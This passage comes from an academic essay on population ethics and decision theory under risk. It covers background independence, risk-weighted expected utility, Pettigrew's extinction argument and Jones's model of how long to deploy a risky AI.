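In the previous section, whether Alice should take a risk depended on how well other people's lives were going, even though her choice didn't affect them. If the total includes everyone who has ever lived and any beings in other galaxies, those people could be far away or long dead. How much risk to take today can therefore depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

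This is a version of the Egyptology objection, which Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised against average utilitarianism in the 1980s. It relies on separability, the principle that whatever is the same under both options does not affect which is better. Background independence is a weaker principle that covers only things we know for certain. The background is all the welfare that a choice doesn't affect.

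The problem arises only with gambles, since without risk an increasing function ranks options by total welfare whatever the background.

### How the risk cutoff moves

Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and a gamble that adds 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the background is b, the risk cutoff is

[u(b + 10) − u(b + 1)] / [u(b + 10) − u(b)].

| Background | No bound | x/(x + 1) | 1 − e^(−x) | tanh x |
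|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45% | 36.8% | 23.8% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 36.8% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 82.5% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 89.1% | 36.8% | 13.5% |

With x/(x + 1), a gamble with a 70 per cent risk of failure is a bad choice if nobody else exists and a good one if distant civilisations have a total welfare of 100. With tanh, happy civilisations elsewhere are a reason for more caution. But tanh also has a lower bound, so if background welfare is −10, the highest acceptable risk of failure is above 99.99999 per cent. Someone who uses tanh therefore needs to know whether life elsewhere is happy or miserable before deciding on almost any gamble of this size.

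This kind of dependence is reasonable for money. In Tarsney's example, a young person choosing a retirement fund cares about her total wealth at 65, including assets her choice doesn't affect. If she has large savings elsewhere, she can sensibly take more risk with the fund. But those savings would support her if the fund failed, whereas happy lives in another galaxy don't help the people who get nothing when a gamble fails here.

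### A bounded function that ignores the background

The exponential function gives the same cutoff in every row of the table. It also ignores an uncertain background, provided the background is independent of the options, meaning that neither the choice nor its result tells us anything about it. Let X be the welfare that an option adds and B the background. Then

EU = 1 − E[e^(−(X + B))] = 1 − E[e^(−X)] × E[e^(−B)],

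where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Independence allows us to split the average of the product into a product of averages. The factor E[e^(−B)] is positive and the same for every option, so if it is finite, the option with the lowest E[e^(−X)] ranks highest whatever the background. The cutoffs that earlier sections calculated with an exponential therefore hold for any background of this kind.

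No other shape with a ceiling has this property. For every gamble to keep its rank when we add b to all totals, u(x + b) must equal u(x) multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. If utility is continuous and increasing, only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this for every b. An exponential can have a ceiling or a floor but not both, so anyone who wants both must violate background independence. Russell uses weaker assumptions than expected utility theory to prove a related result, that background independence and some other plausible principles together imply recklessness about good outcomes or about bad ones.

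Because the utility function 1 − e^(−x) has no lower bound, it can give great weight to small chances of large losses. Starting from a total of 0, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 units is worse than losing 6 units for certain. The proof also fails if the probability that the background total B is below −x shrinks more slowly than e^(−x), because E[e^(−B)] is then infinite and every option has an expected utility of minus infinity. The thick-tailed distributions that Tarsney considers for the value of the universe would have this effect if they allowed for bad totals as well as good ones.

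### When the background is linked to the options

The exponential also loses its advantage when the background depends on the same events as the gamble. If the background is 5 when the gamble would succeed and 0 when it would fail, the cutoff falls from 36.8 to 0.4 per cent. If the two values are swapped, the cutoff rises to 98.9 per cent.

Such links are plausible. If humanity could settle other galaxies, other civilisations probably could too. The gamble on a much larger future would then tend to succeed when the universe already contains a great deal of welfare.

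Beckstead and Thomas use a link of this kind to show that every timid theory depends on distant events, whatever the shape of its utility function. They compare three prospects. The version below counts good futures and uses the first section's curve, which has a ceiling at 2.

| | 9.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Prospect B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Prospect C | 7 + N | 0 | 0 |

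Suppose the seven good futures in prospect A would be in another galaxy, beyond our influence. A is then what happens if we create nothing. Choosing B adds a 0.1 per cent chance of seven good futures here, and choosing C adds a 9.9 per cent chance of N good futures here. B has an expected utility of 0.1984, while C's cannot exceed 0.1980 however large N is. Yet if N is a billion, C seems far better, since it offers vastly more good futures here with 99 times the probability. If the other galaxy were empty, C would have an expected utility of about 0.198 and B only 0.002.

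With 40 distant futures instead of seven, B can rank above C even if C would create a trillion times as many futures with a trillion times the probability. Beckstead and Thomas say modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they find ones this large deeply troubling.

In another case, called "Lingering doubt", a utopia has well-documented histories that describe a past as good as the present. Historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a much worse past. The inhabitants can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the histories are true, or one that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

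Suppose that total welfare is 20 if the histories are true and 1 if the conspiracy theory is true, which has a probability of one in 10,000. The policy for everyone would add 0.001 to the total, and the policy for a few would add a thousandth as much. The policy for everyone therefore adds ten million times as much expected welfare. But with the function 1 − e^(−x), an extra unit of welfare adds about 180 million times as much utility at a total of 1 as at a total of 20. The policy for a few therefore adds about 18 times as much expected utility, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

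The result depends on the shape of the function. With x/(x + 1), the policy for everyone adds about 90,000 times as much expected utility as the policy for a few, which would rank higher only if total welfare under the true histories were above about 6,300. So a function that levels off slowly makes this problem rarer, but its cutoffs depend on the background even when there is no such link.

### When a bounded view acts like an unbounded one

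A bounded view acts much like an unbounded one if the slope of its utility curve barely changes between the outcomes at stake. With x/(x + k), the slope changes more slowly in percentage terms as the total grows, so the curve is nearly linear across any given gamble if the happy background is large enough. With 1 − e^(−x/L), the slope falls by 63 per cent over every stretch of length L, however large the background is, so the curve is nearly linear only if L is large compared with everything at stake.

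Forethought adds that, on a bounded view, losses would matter much more than gains even in a large universe. The size of this difference also depends on the function. At a background of 100 units, losing 10 units matters 22 per cent more than gaining 10 if the function is x/(x + 1), but about 22,000 times as much if it is 1 − e^(−x).

Even with x/(x + 1), a small chance that the background is 0 can greatly lower the cutoff. If the background is 100 with a probability of 99 per cent and 0 otherwise, the cutoff is 49 per cent, much closer to the 45 per cent for an empty universe than to the 89 per cent for a background of 100. The unlikely case has this much effect because success adds about 1,000 times as much utility if the background is 0. Even if the chance of an empty background is one in a thousand, the cutoff is only 67 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity might be alone should therefore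 be much more cautious than an unbounded view recommends, even if they think it probably isn't.

A large background population has a more predictable effect on average utilitarianism and variable-value views. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that as the background population grows, these views come to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, which counts each person by how far their welfare exceeds a fixed level. Here that level is the average welfare of the background population.

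The reason is simple for average utilitarianism. Suppose the background contains Z people with an average welfare of c. Adding m people with a total welfare of T changes the average by

(T − c × m)/(Z + m).

Critical-level utilitarians want to maximise the numerator. If Z is much larger than m, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the two views give the same ranking.

Tarsney and Thomas use this to compare the value of avoiding a catastrophe with that of helping people alive today. Avoiding the catastrophe allows 10^17 future people to live with a welfare of 2. The alternative raises the welfare of 10 billion current people from 1 to 1.5. The background population has an average welfare of 0.

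| Background population | Value of avoiding the catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of helping current people |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 10^13 | 4,000 |
| 10^20 | 40 million |

Total utilitarianism also gives a ratio of 40 million. The figure of 10^13 is a low estimate of the number of mammals that have lived in the past 66 million years, with each mammal discounted for its lifespan and number of neurons. The figure of 10^20 assumes a thousand other civilisations, each as large as ours could become.

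These results don't transfer directly to bounded total utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism depends on the number of people in the background and their average welfare, while a bounded function of the total depends on their total welfare, and Tarsney and Thomas think even the sign of that total is unclear. If small wild animals make up most of the background, average welfare is probably close to zero and may well be negative. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of it, average welfare could be very high or very low.

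### From separability to recklessness

The three prospects above also give an argument for recklessness. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, C must be better than B, because C adds something better here. So a slightly lower probability of a much larger payoff must be better, which is not always true on a timid theory. Repeating this step, as in the devil's method, leads to recklessness.

Russell gives a shorter proof that uses stochastic dominance. In Kosonen's presentation, the safe option creates one happy life for certain, and the background is the population of a distant planet. For example, the risky option might have a 10 per cent chance of creating 11 happy lives and otherwise create none. If the risky option would succeed, the planet is empty, and if it would fail, the planet is equally likely to have any number of happy inhabitants from 1 to 10.

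| Total number of happy lives | Probability with the safe option | Probability with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The risky option differs only in moving 1 per cent of the probability from the worst total to the best, so it dominates. If the planet is irrelevant, the risky option must also be better without it. The same construction works for any probability p, provided the prize is larger than 1/p lives. A one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001 happy lives must therefore be better than creating one for certain.

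Anyone who maximises the expected value of an increasing, bounded function respects stochastic dominance. To avoid the conclusion, they must prefer the risky option when the planet exists but, in some cases of this kind, the safe option when it doesn't.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses an independent background instead, in what Russell calls the Indology argument. Archaeologists know less about the ancient Indus Valley than about ancient Egypt, so we are very uncertain how much welfare its people had. If this uncertainty is wide enough, a long shot at an enormous payoff can stochastically dominate a modest sure gain, as Tarsney's work showed. Suppose that recklessness is false, so that the long shot is not better when there is no background. By background independence, it would also not be better if we knew exactly how much welfare the Indus Valley had contained. We would then have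 to judge the long shot better until we did the research, even though we knew that any possible finding would lead us to judge that it isn't. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

A function with both a ceiling and a floor avoids this inconsistency because it lacks background independence, so some possible discoveries about the Indus Valley would make the long shot better. The exponential function keeps background independence, but the argument then works only if the background is so likely to be terrible that E[e^(−B)] is infinite. If E[e^(−B)] were finite, the dominant option would have the higher expected utility both with and without the background.

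Russell also shows that Wilkinson's premises contradict one another. One premise that Wilkinson uses to support recklessness says that an option can't be better overall if, for some question, it wouldn't be better whatever the answer. But a reckless theory that respects stochastic dominance breaks this rule in St Petersburg games, for much the same reason that Lin paid to avoid free information.

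### Separability against stochastic dominance

Russell's main reply is that if only the number of happy lives matters, no theory can satisfy both separability and stochastic dominance. Suppose someone tosses one coin until it lands heads, and tosses a second coin once. Lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy lives if the first coin first lands heads on toss n. Lottery X creates one happy life if the second coin lands heads, and twice as many as W minus one if it lands tails. Lottery Y is the same as X, but with the outcomes for the second coin's heads and tails swapped.

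| First heads on toss | Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Tails | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Heads | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Tails | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has the same chances of creating two, four, eight, and so on, so W dominates X, and it dominates Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and W there, which must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create as many lives as two copies of W, so neither pair can be better.

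Since stochastic dominance is hard to give up, Russell concludes that we should trust our intuitions about separability less. Even for a total utilitarian whose utility function is unbounded, events in another galaxy can change which of two lotteries is better.

This weakens the objection to a bound but doesn't remove it. The proof needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. When every prospect has finitely many outcomes, expected total welfare satisfies both principles, but a bounded function of the total violates separability even in cases with only two or three. An opponent of bounds could therefore accept separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, which Russell calls simple separability. Russell asks what could justify this restriction, since the idea that distant events are irrelevant supports the unrestricted principle just as well. One possible answer is that infinite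 lotteries cause trouble for many otherwise sound principles, but an opponent who gives this answer can no longer say that distant events never matter.

Another option keeps full separability by applying one bounded function to nearby welfare and another to distant welfare, then adding the results. It also satisfies stochastic dominance and is not reckless. But no improvement in a distant galaxy, however large, can make up for certain losses here. It also makes location matter. If both functions are x/(x + 1), ten units of welfare in one place have a utility of 0.91, while five units in each place have a utility of 1.67. A total utilitarian has to treat those outcomes as equally good.

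### Bounding only the difference one makes

Another way to keep distant events out of the ranking is to apply the bounded function only to the difference an option makes compared with doing nothing. With x/(x + 1), the cutoff is then 45 per cent whatever the background, C is better than B, and the inhabitants of the utopia should choose the policy that benefits everyone.

A related proposal counts only welfare that lies in one's own future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that past and distant welfare are both part of how good the world is, and that it is hard to see why an act should be right if it improves part of the world but makes the whole worse. Ignoring the past also makes plans unstable. Suppose a civilisation is sure to enjoy 100 units of welfare this century and can take the gamble on 10 in the next. With x/(x + 1), the cutoff is 89 per cent now, so it plans to accept a 60 per cent risk.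 Once the century is over, the 100 units no longer count and the cutoff is 45 per cent, so the civilisation abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

Bounding the difference avoids this particular reversal but conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and an action has these effects:

| | Total if we do nothing | Total if we act | Difference |
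|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 2.01 | +2.01 |
| State 2 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| State 3 | 2 | 1.01 | −0.99 |

Doing nothing gives equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, and acting gives equal chances of 0.01, 1.01 and 2.01, so acting dominates. But if we apply tanh to the differences, one large gain counts for less than two moderate losses, so acting has an expected score of about −0.18 and ranks below doing nothing.

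Beckstead and Thomas also cite Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2022), who object to evaluating the difference one makes. Greaves and colleagues developed their objections for risk aversion, but Beckstead and Thomas say the objections apply to all timid views.

Bounding differences can also lead a group to choose badly. Suppose each of a thousand people can either add 1 unit of welfare for certain or take an independent, even chance of adding 10. Anyone who applies x/(x + 1) or 1 − e^(−x) to their own difference will choose the sure gain, because a 50 per cent risk of adding nothing is above both cutoffs. Together they will add 1,000 units, whereas if they all gambled they would add about 5,000, with less than one chance in 10^150 of adding fewer than 1,000. Applying x/(x + 1) to the total instead would favour the thousand gambles. Applying 1 − e^(−x) to the total would still favour the sure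 gains, because under this function the other independent gambles do not affect how each gamble ranks against its sure gain.

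## Adding risk weights to a bounded function

A bounded function makes people cautious by lowering the scores of very good outcomes. People can also be cautious by giving less weight to the chance of a good outcome, whatever its score. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak turns this idea into a rule called risk-weighted expected utility.

### Two reasons to refuse a coin toss

Buchak describes two people who both prefer a certain $50 to a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only if the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

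Buchak's rule describes Bob with three functions. His utilities measure how much he wants each outcome, and his probabilities measure how likely he thinks it is. His risk function, r, measures how far he will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. If a gamble gives a better outcome b with probability q and a worse outcome a otherwise, its risk-weighted expected utility is

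REU = u(a) + r(q) × [u(b) − u(a)].

The formula starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible gain, multiplied by r(q) instead of q. The function r rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², a 50 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of 25 per cent, so Bob values the coin toss at $25. Any r that gets steeper as q rises makes a person averse to risk in this way.

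With more than two outcomes, the rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next best, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that better outcome. Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. Its expected payout is $2, but with r(q) = q² and utility linear in money it is worth 1 + (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 2), or about $1.38. If r always increases, shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one always raises the score, so the rule satisfies stochastic dominance.

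A result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Buchak cites, shows why it matters whether the utility function or the risk function explains a person's caution. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility with a concave utility function, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The extra utility of a dollar has to shrink by at least an eleventh with every additional $210, so utility soon levels off. Mild caution about small gambles would therefore imply a very low ceiling on utility. A risk function can explain the same caution without that ceiling. With linear utility and r(1/2) = 0.47, the person refuses the small gamble but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200.

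### The effect on the risk cutoff

Suppose acting leads to catastrophe, with a utility of 0, with probability p, and otherwise to y. Its risk-weighted expected utility is r(1 − p) × u(y). Waiting gives u(x) for certain, so acting ranks at least as high when

r(1 − p) ≥ u(x)/u(y).

If r(q) = q, this is the earlier cutoff. If r(q) = q², the cutoff is 1 − √(u(x)/u(y)). For a tenfold gain with linear utility, the cutoff falls from 90 per cent to 1 − √0.1, or about 68 per cent. The table compares linear utility with the first section's curve, which has a ceiling at 2.

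| Size of the larger future | Linear utility | Linear utility, r(q) = q² | Curve | Curve, r(q) = q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 50% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% | 29% |

Square-root utility without risk weights also gave a cutoff of 68 per cent for the tenfold future. It agrees with linear utility and r(q) = q² on every choice between a sure future and a gamble that risks extinction, but only if extinction leaves nothing. If ten good futures exist elsewhere whatever happens, the cutoff rises to 88 per cent under square-root utility. It stays at 68 per cent under linear utility with r(q) = q², because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the differences between them.

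An uncertain background does change the risk-weighted cutoff. If the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain nothing or ten good futures, independently of the gamble, the cutoff rises from 68 to 83 per cent. Risk weights therefore violate separability even when utility is unbounded.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the bottom half of consequences as about the top half is close to the limit of reasonableness. That weighting makes r(1/2) equal to 1/6, which fits the function r(q) = q^2.58. Even with r this steep, the tenfold future justifies a 59 per cent risk of extinction if utility is linear.

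### Why a large enough prize still wins

A gamble that pays y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has a value of r(p) × u(y). If r(p) is above zero and u is unbounded, this value can grow without limit. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, so the gamble is still preferred to a sure option if its prize has more than a trillion times the utility.

The St Petersburg game shows the same thing. With r(q) = q² and linear utility, the game that pays 2ⁿ dollars is worth only $3. If the prizes are 4ⁿ dollars instead, each step up adds $3 to the game's value, so the value is infinite again, just as Menger's larger prizes made expected utility infinite under Cramer's square-root function.

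A risk function that was zero for small enough probabilities, like the one tail discounting uses, would prevent this, but Buchak requires r to increase everywhere so that every possible improvement gets some weight. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) keeps that requirement but lets the weights become infinite. One version gives the worst outcome priority over all others while still respecting stochastic dominance. It avoids recklessness, but it would refuse any risk of extinction, however small, whenever a safe option was available.

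A bound limits how much a larger prize can matter, so it caps the risk that any prize can justify, which the risk function alone can't do. If no utility exceeds U, the cap is the value of p at which r(1 − p) = u(x)/U. The risk function determines how likely the prize must be to justify the gamble.

### Whether using both counts caution twice

Using risk weights with a bounded function is consistent if the ceiling describes value itself. Someone may think that a thousand good futures are barely better than a hundred and also, like Bob, want to be sure of getting something. Either attitude could change without the other.

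Adding risk weights counts the same reluctance to gamble twice if the height of the ceiling already comes from judgements about gambles. Suppose someone would never accept more than a 20 per cent risk of extinction to improve on Common-sense utopia. Under expected utility theory, this puts the utopia at 80 per cent of the ceiling. If they then add r(q) = q² and keep the 80 per cent, the highest risk they would accept falls to 11 per cent, which is stricter than their original judgement.

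The remedy is to recalculate the ceiling with the risk function included. With r(q) = q², a cutoff of 20 per cent puts the utopia at 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the ceiling. On the exponential curve, this raises L from 0.62 utopias to 0.98. A ceiling is still necessary, because refusing a gamble however large the prize requires a bound under any risk function.

Someone who thinks value is unbounded, and who bounds utility only out of caution, will find it harder to justify adding risk weights. Their bound already expresses an attitude to risk in value, which is the purpose of Buchak's risk function, so they would have to explain why they need both. They could answer that the bound rules out recklessness and the risk function applies to ordinary gambles.

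### Independence and choices over time

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against the independence axiom. In Buchak's version, a person makes two choices:

- a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, or an 11 per cent chance of $1 million;
- $1 million for certain, or an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

Most people choose the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in one pair of options and the certain $1 million in the other. No utilities make both choices maximise expected utility, because the pairs differ only in what happens in 89 per cent of cases, and that is the same for both options in each pair. Risk weights allow both choices. With r(q) = q², raising a probability from 99 to 100 per cent adds more than nine times as much weight as raising it from 10 to 11 per cent. But Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's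 Risk and Rationality* that a theory of how people should choose may not need to match how they do choose.

The usual objection is that violating independence leads to bad sequences of choices. Suppose a civilisation has linear utility and r(q) = q², and acting for the tenfold future carries a 60 per cent risk of extinction. Acting scores 0.4² × 10 = 1.6 and waiting scores 1, so it would act. Now suppose a coin toss comes first. Heads secures the good future, and tails leaves the choice between waiting and acting. Before the toss, a plan to act on tails scores only 0.85, while a plan to wait scores 1 because it guarantees the good future.

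The civilisation would therefore like to wait if the coin lands tails, but it knows that it will act once the coin has landed. It would give up a tenth of the good future's value to remove the option of acting, since 0.9 is better than 0.85. Yet it could have kept the whole good future by not acting.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, discusses a related case in which Sheila, a birdwatcher, chooses one nature reserve for Wednesday and another for Thursday. On each day she can see 49 new species for certain, or take a gamble that yields 100 or none depending on whether the migration has started. The two gambles pay off in opposite circumstances. If she makes each choice separately, she takes the certain option twice and sees 98 species, although gambling twice guarantees 100. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows both choices are coming, she will foresee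 how the first affects the second and take both gambles. If she doesn't know, he argues, her mistake is no stranger than that of an expected utility maximiser who makes a losing set of bets because new evidence changes her probabilities between them.

Foresight protects Sheila, but it makes the civilisation pay. Buchak's more basic answer is that independence begs the question. It assumes that a chance of something adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else the gamble contains, which people who care about the gamble as a whole deny. In Buchak's view, rational people may decide how much weight to give a guaranteed minimum, just as they may choose their ends.

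Buchak also defends paying to avoid free information, arguing that information can mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe a case that this defence doesn't cover. Civilisation on two planets has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a dystopia on both (−100 each) and a 70 per cent chance of becoming a utopia on both (+100 each). With r(q) = q², that gamble is worse than extinction on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Ending itself now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might prevent the gamble that the rule ranks below extinction. Waiting scores lower because it adds a possible middling result, with both planets empty, that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

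Defenders of a bound who accept Buchak's answer lose one of their stronger arguments. Lin's money pump also depends on an agent paying to avoid free information, and someone who excuses such payments when they come from risk weights can't use them as an objection to unbounded utility. Defenders would then have to rely mainly on the implausibility of recklessness.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

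Giving bad outcomes extra weight also gives extra weight to futures worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what this implies for a total utilitarian with unbounded utility. Utility is measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and the last column applies the risk weighting r(q) = q².

| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk weight |
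|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, so preventing extinction has a large positive expected value. Squaring the probabilities reverses this, because it gives the miserable future 2,000 times the weight of the happy one. Pettigrew assumes that a donation can slightly raise or lower the probability of extinction, and that the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. The donation that makes a painless extinction more likely then ranks highest. With somewhat different numbers, Pettigrew reaches the same result for any r(q) = qⁿ with n above 1.5. At n = 1.5, which is moderately cautious,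 an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

Pettigrew does not advise anyone to act on this conclusion and remains agnostic about which assumption to reject. The probabilities are guesses, but the conclusion can hold even if misery is unlikely. It depends on the miserable future being about as bad as the happy one is good, and on both mattering far more than any outcome in between. Art and knowledge might make the happy future better than its pleasures alone would, but with r(q) = q² it would have to be about 900 times better than Pettigrew assumes to reverse the ranking.

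Bounding utility on both sides changes the result much more easily. Suppose the ceiling and floor are equally far from zero, and the mediocre future gets halfway to the ceiling. That future then adds about 0.49 to the score of survival, while the miserable one subtracts only 0.0000002. A ceiling without a floor has the opposite effect.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise two practical objections to hastening extinction that hold for any utility function. First, working against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, is better if it reduces the probability of misery by as much, because it shifts that probability to good futures. Second, people are very unlikely to agree to die out, and realistic routes to extinction involve wars and other disasters that could leave survivors in a miserable future. Attempts to end humanity might therefore make the worst outcome more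 likely.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

People have different risk functions, so anyone making a choice that affects everyone needs a way to settle on one. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. All eight agree about the odds and how good or bad each outcome would be, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that when a choice could harm people, we should combine their risk functions and give the cautious ones extra weight.

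Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) gives a stricter rule, that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew objects that the rule would apply even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person was so cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent explains the climbing case better. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out the patient's risk function.

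Combining attitudes also fails to give people what they want. Suppose Ann and Bob both have Allais's preferences, and a policy-maker must choose between two policies:

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small benefit, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

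Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her the small benefit. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit than a 2 per cent chance of the small one. But the total benefit is the same under both policies in every column, so any risk function applied to the total ranks them equally. Mogensen argues that respecting Ann's and Bob's attitudes requires choosing the first policy, and that Pettigrew's method therefore doesn't respect them. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the decision itself. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy two people who both wanted the policy that wasn't chosen.

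Applying each person's risk function to their own prospects would satisfy Ann and Bob. But Mogensen argues that this fails when the choice affects who will exist, because someone who might never exist has no welfare in some outcomes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices can shape future people's attitudes to risk. A parent might choose between having a child now, who would face a risky life and grow up cautious, and a different child later, who would have a safe life and grow up to love risk. If the child's attitude determines which option is right, each option is wrong once the parent chooses it.

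Possible future people therefore can't settle the matter, though their welfare still counts in the total. For a decision that affects everyone, the risk function should be one that people alive now have accepted through their representatives, because a private decision-maker has no special claim to impose their own. Where no such agreement exists, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention a test that ranks one option above another only if every reasonable risk function does, which is more even-handed than favouring the cautious. Suppose the reasonable functions run from r(q) = q to r(q) = q^2.58, and a safe future has 80 per cent of the highest possible value. A gamble on the best possible future then passes the test if the risk of extinction is below about 8 per cent, and fails under every function if the risk is above 20 per cent. Between those figures, the answer depends on whose attitude to risk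 counts, and a decision-maker without a mandate has no good claim to take the gamble.

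## Ranking AI deployment by consumption and years of life

Forethought's score of 0.8 for Common-sense utopia is based on intuitions about gambles that nobody has faced. Economists can instead estimate an upper bound on utility from what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) applies this method to advanced AI, which could make people much richer by speeding up research but could also cause human extinction if its goals conflict with ours.

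In Jones's models, a planner decides whether to use the AI, or for how long, by maximising the expected sum of everyone's utility. Extinction has a utility of 0. Each person's utility in a year is a CRRA function of their consumption, so any bound applies only to one person's utility in a single year.

### From the value of a year of life to a ceiling

Studies of the risks people accept suggest that a typical American aged 40 would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. That puts the value of a life at $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000.

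To convert this to utility, let today's consumption be 1, and choose the unit of utility so that a small increase in consumption from that level adds an equal amount of utility. A year of life at today's consumption then has a utility of 6. Jones adds a constant, ū, to the CRRA formula so that life is better than death, and this constant is also the ceiling on utility when gamma is above 1. If gamma is 2, the formula alone gives −1 at today's consumption, so ū must be 7. If gamma is 3, it gives −0.5, so ū must be 6.5. With log utility (a gamma of 1), the function is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption, and it has no ceiling.

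A typical American therefore already gets 6/7 of the highest possible utility if gamma is 2, and 12/13 if gamma is 3. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, even unlimited consumption can justify an extinction risk of at most 14.3 per cent in the first case and 7.7 per cent in the second. Under log utility, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

These limits depend on the value of a year of life. They would rise to 25 and 14.3 per cent if a year were worth three times annual consumption instead of six, and fall to 7.7 and 4 per cent if it were worth twelve times. What people pay for safety shows only the level and slope of the curve at today's consumption. The rest of the curve, including its height, comes from the CRRA formula and the choice of gamma.

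People with different incomes will disagree about how much risk to accept, even if they share a utility function. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the average has a utility of 5, so unlimited consumption would justify a risk of up to 29 per cent for them. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is 7 per cent. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on AI than richer people.

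### How long to use a dangerous technology

In Jones's simpler model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones describes the risk figures as made up and chose a growth rate favourable to AI, well above the US average of about 2 per cent a year over 150 years.

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the expected loss of life. The gain is 10 per cent of consumption. The loss is 1 per cent of the value of a year of life. This loss equals 6 per cent of consumption at first, but the percentage rises as people get richer. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal. The size of the population and the discount rate don't matter, since they multiply the gain and the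 loss equally.

| Utility function | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| Gamma of 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| Gamma of 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable because the value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption, rises so slowly as consumption grows. Doubling consumption raises that multiple from 6 to only 6.7. The same doubling raises it to 13 if gamma is 2 and 25.5 if gamma is 3.

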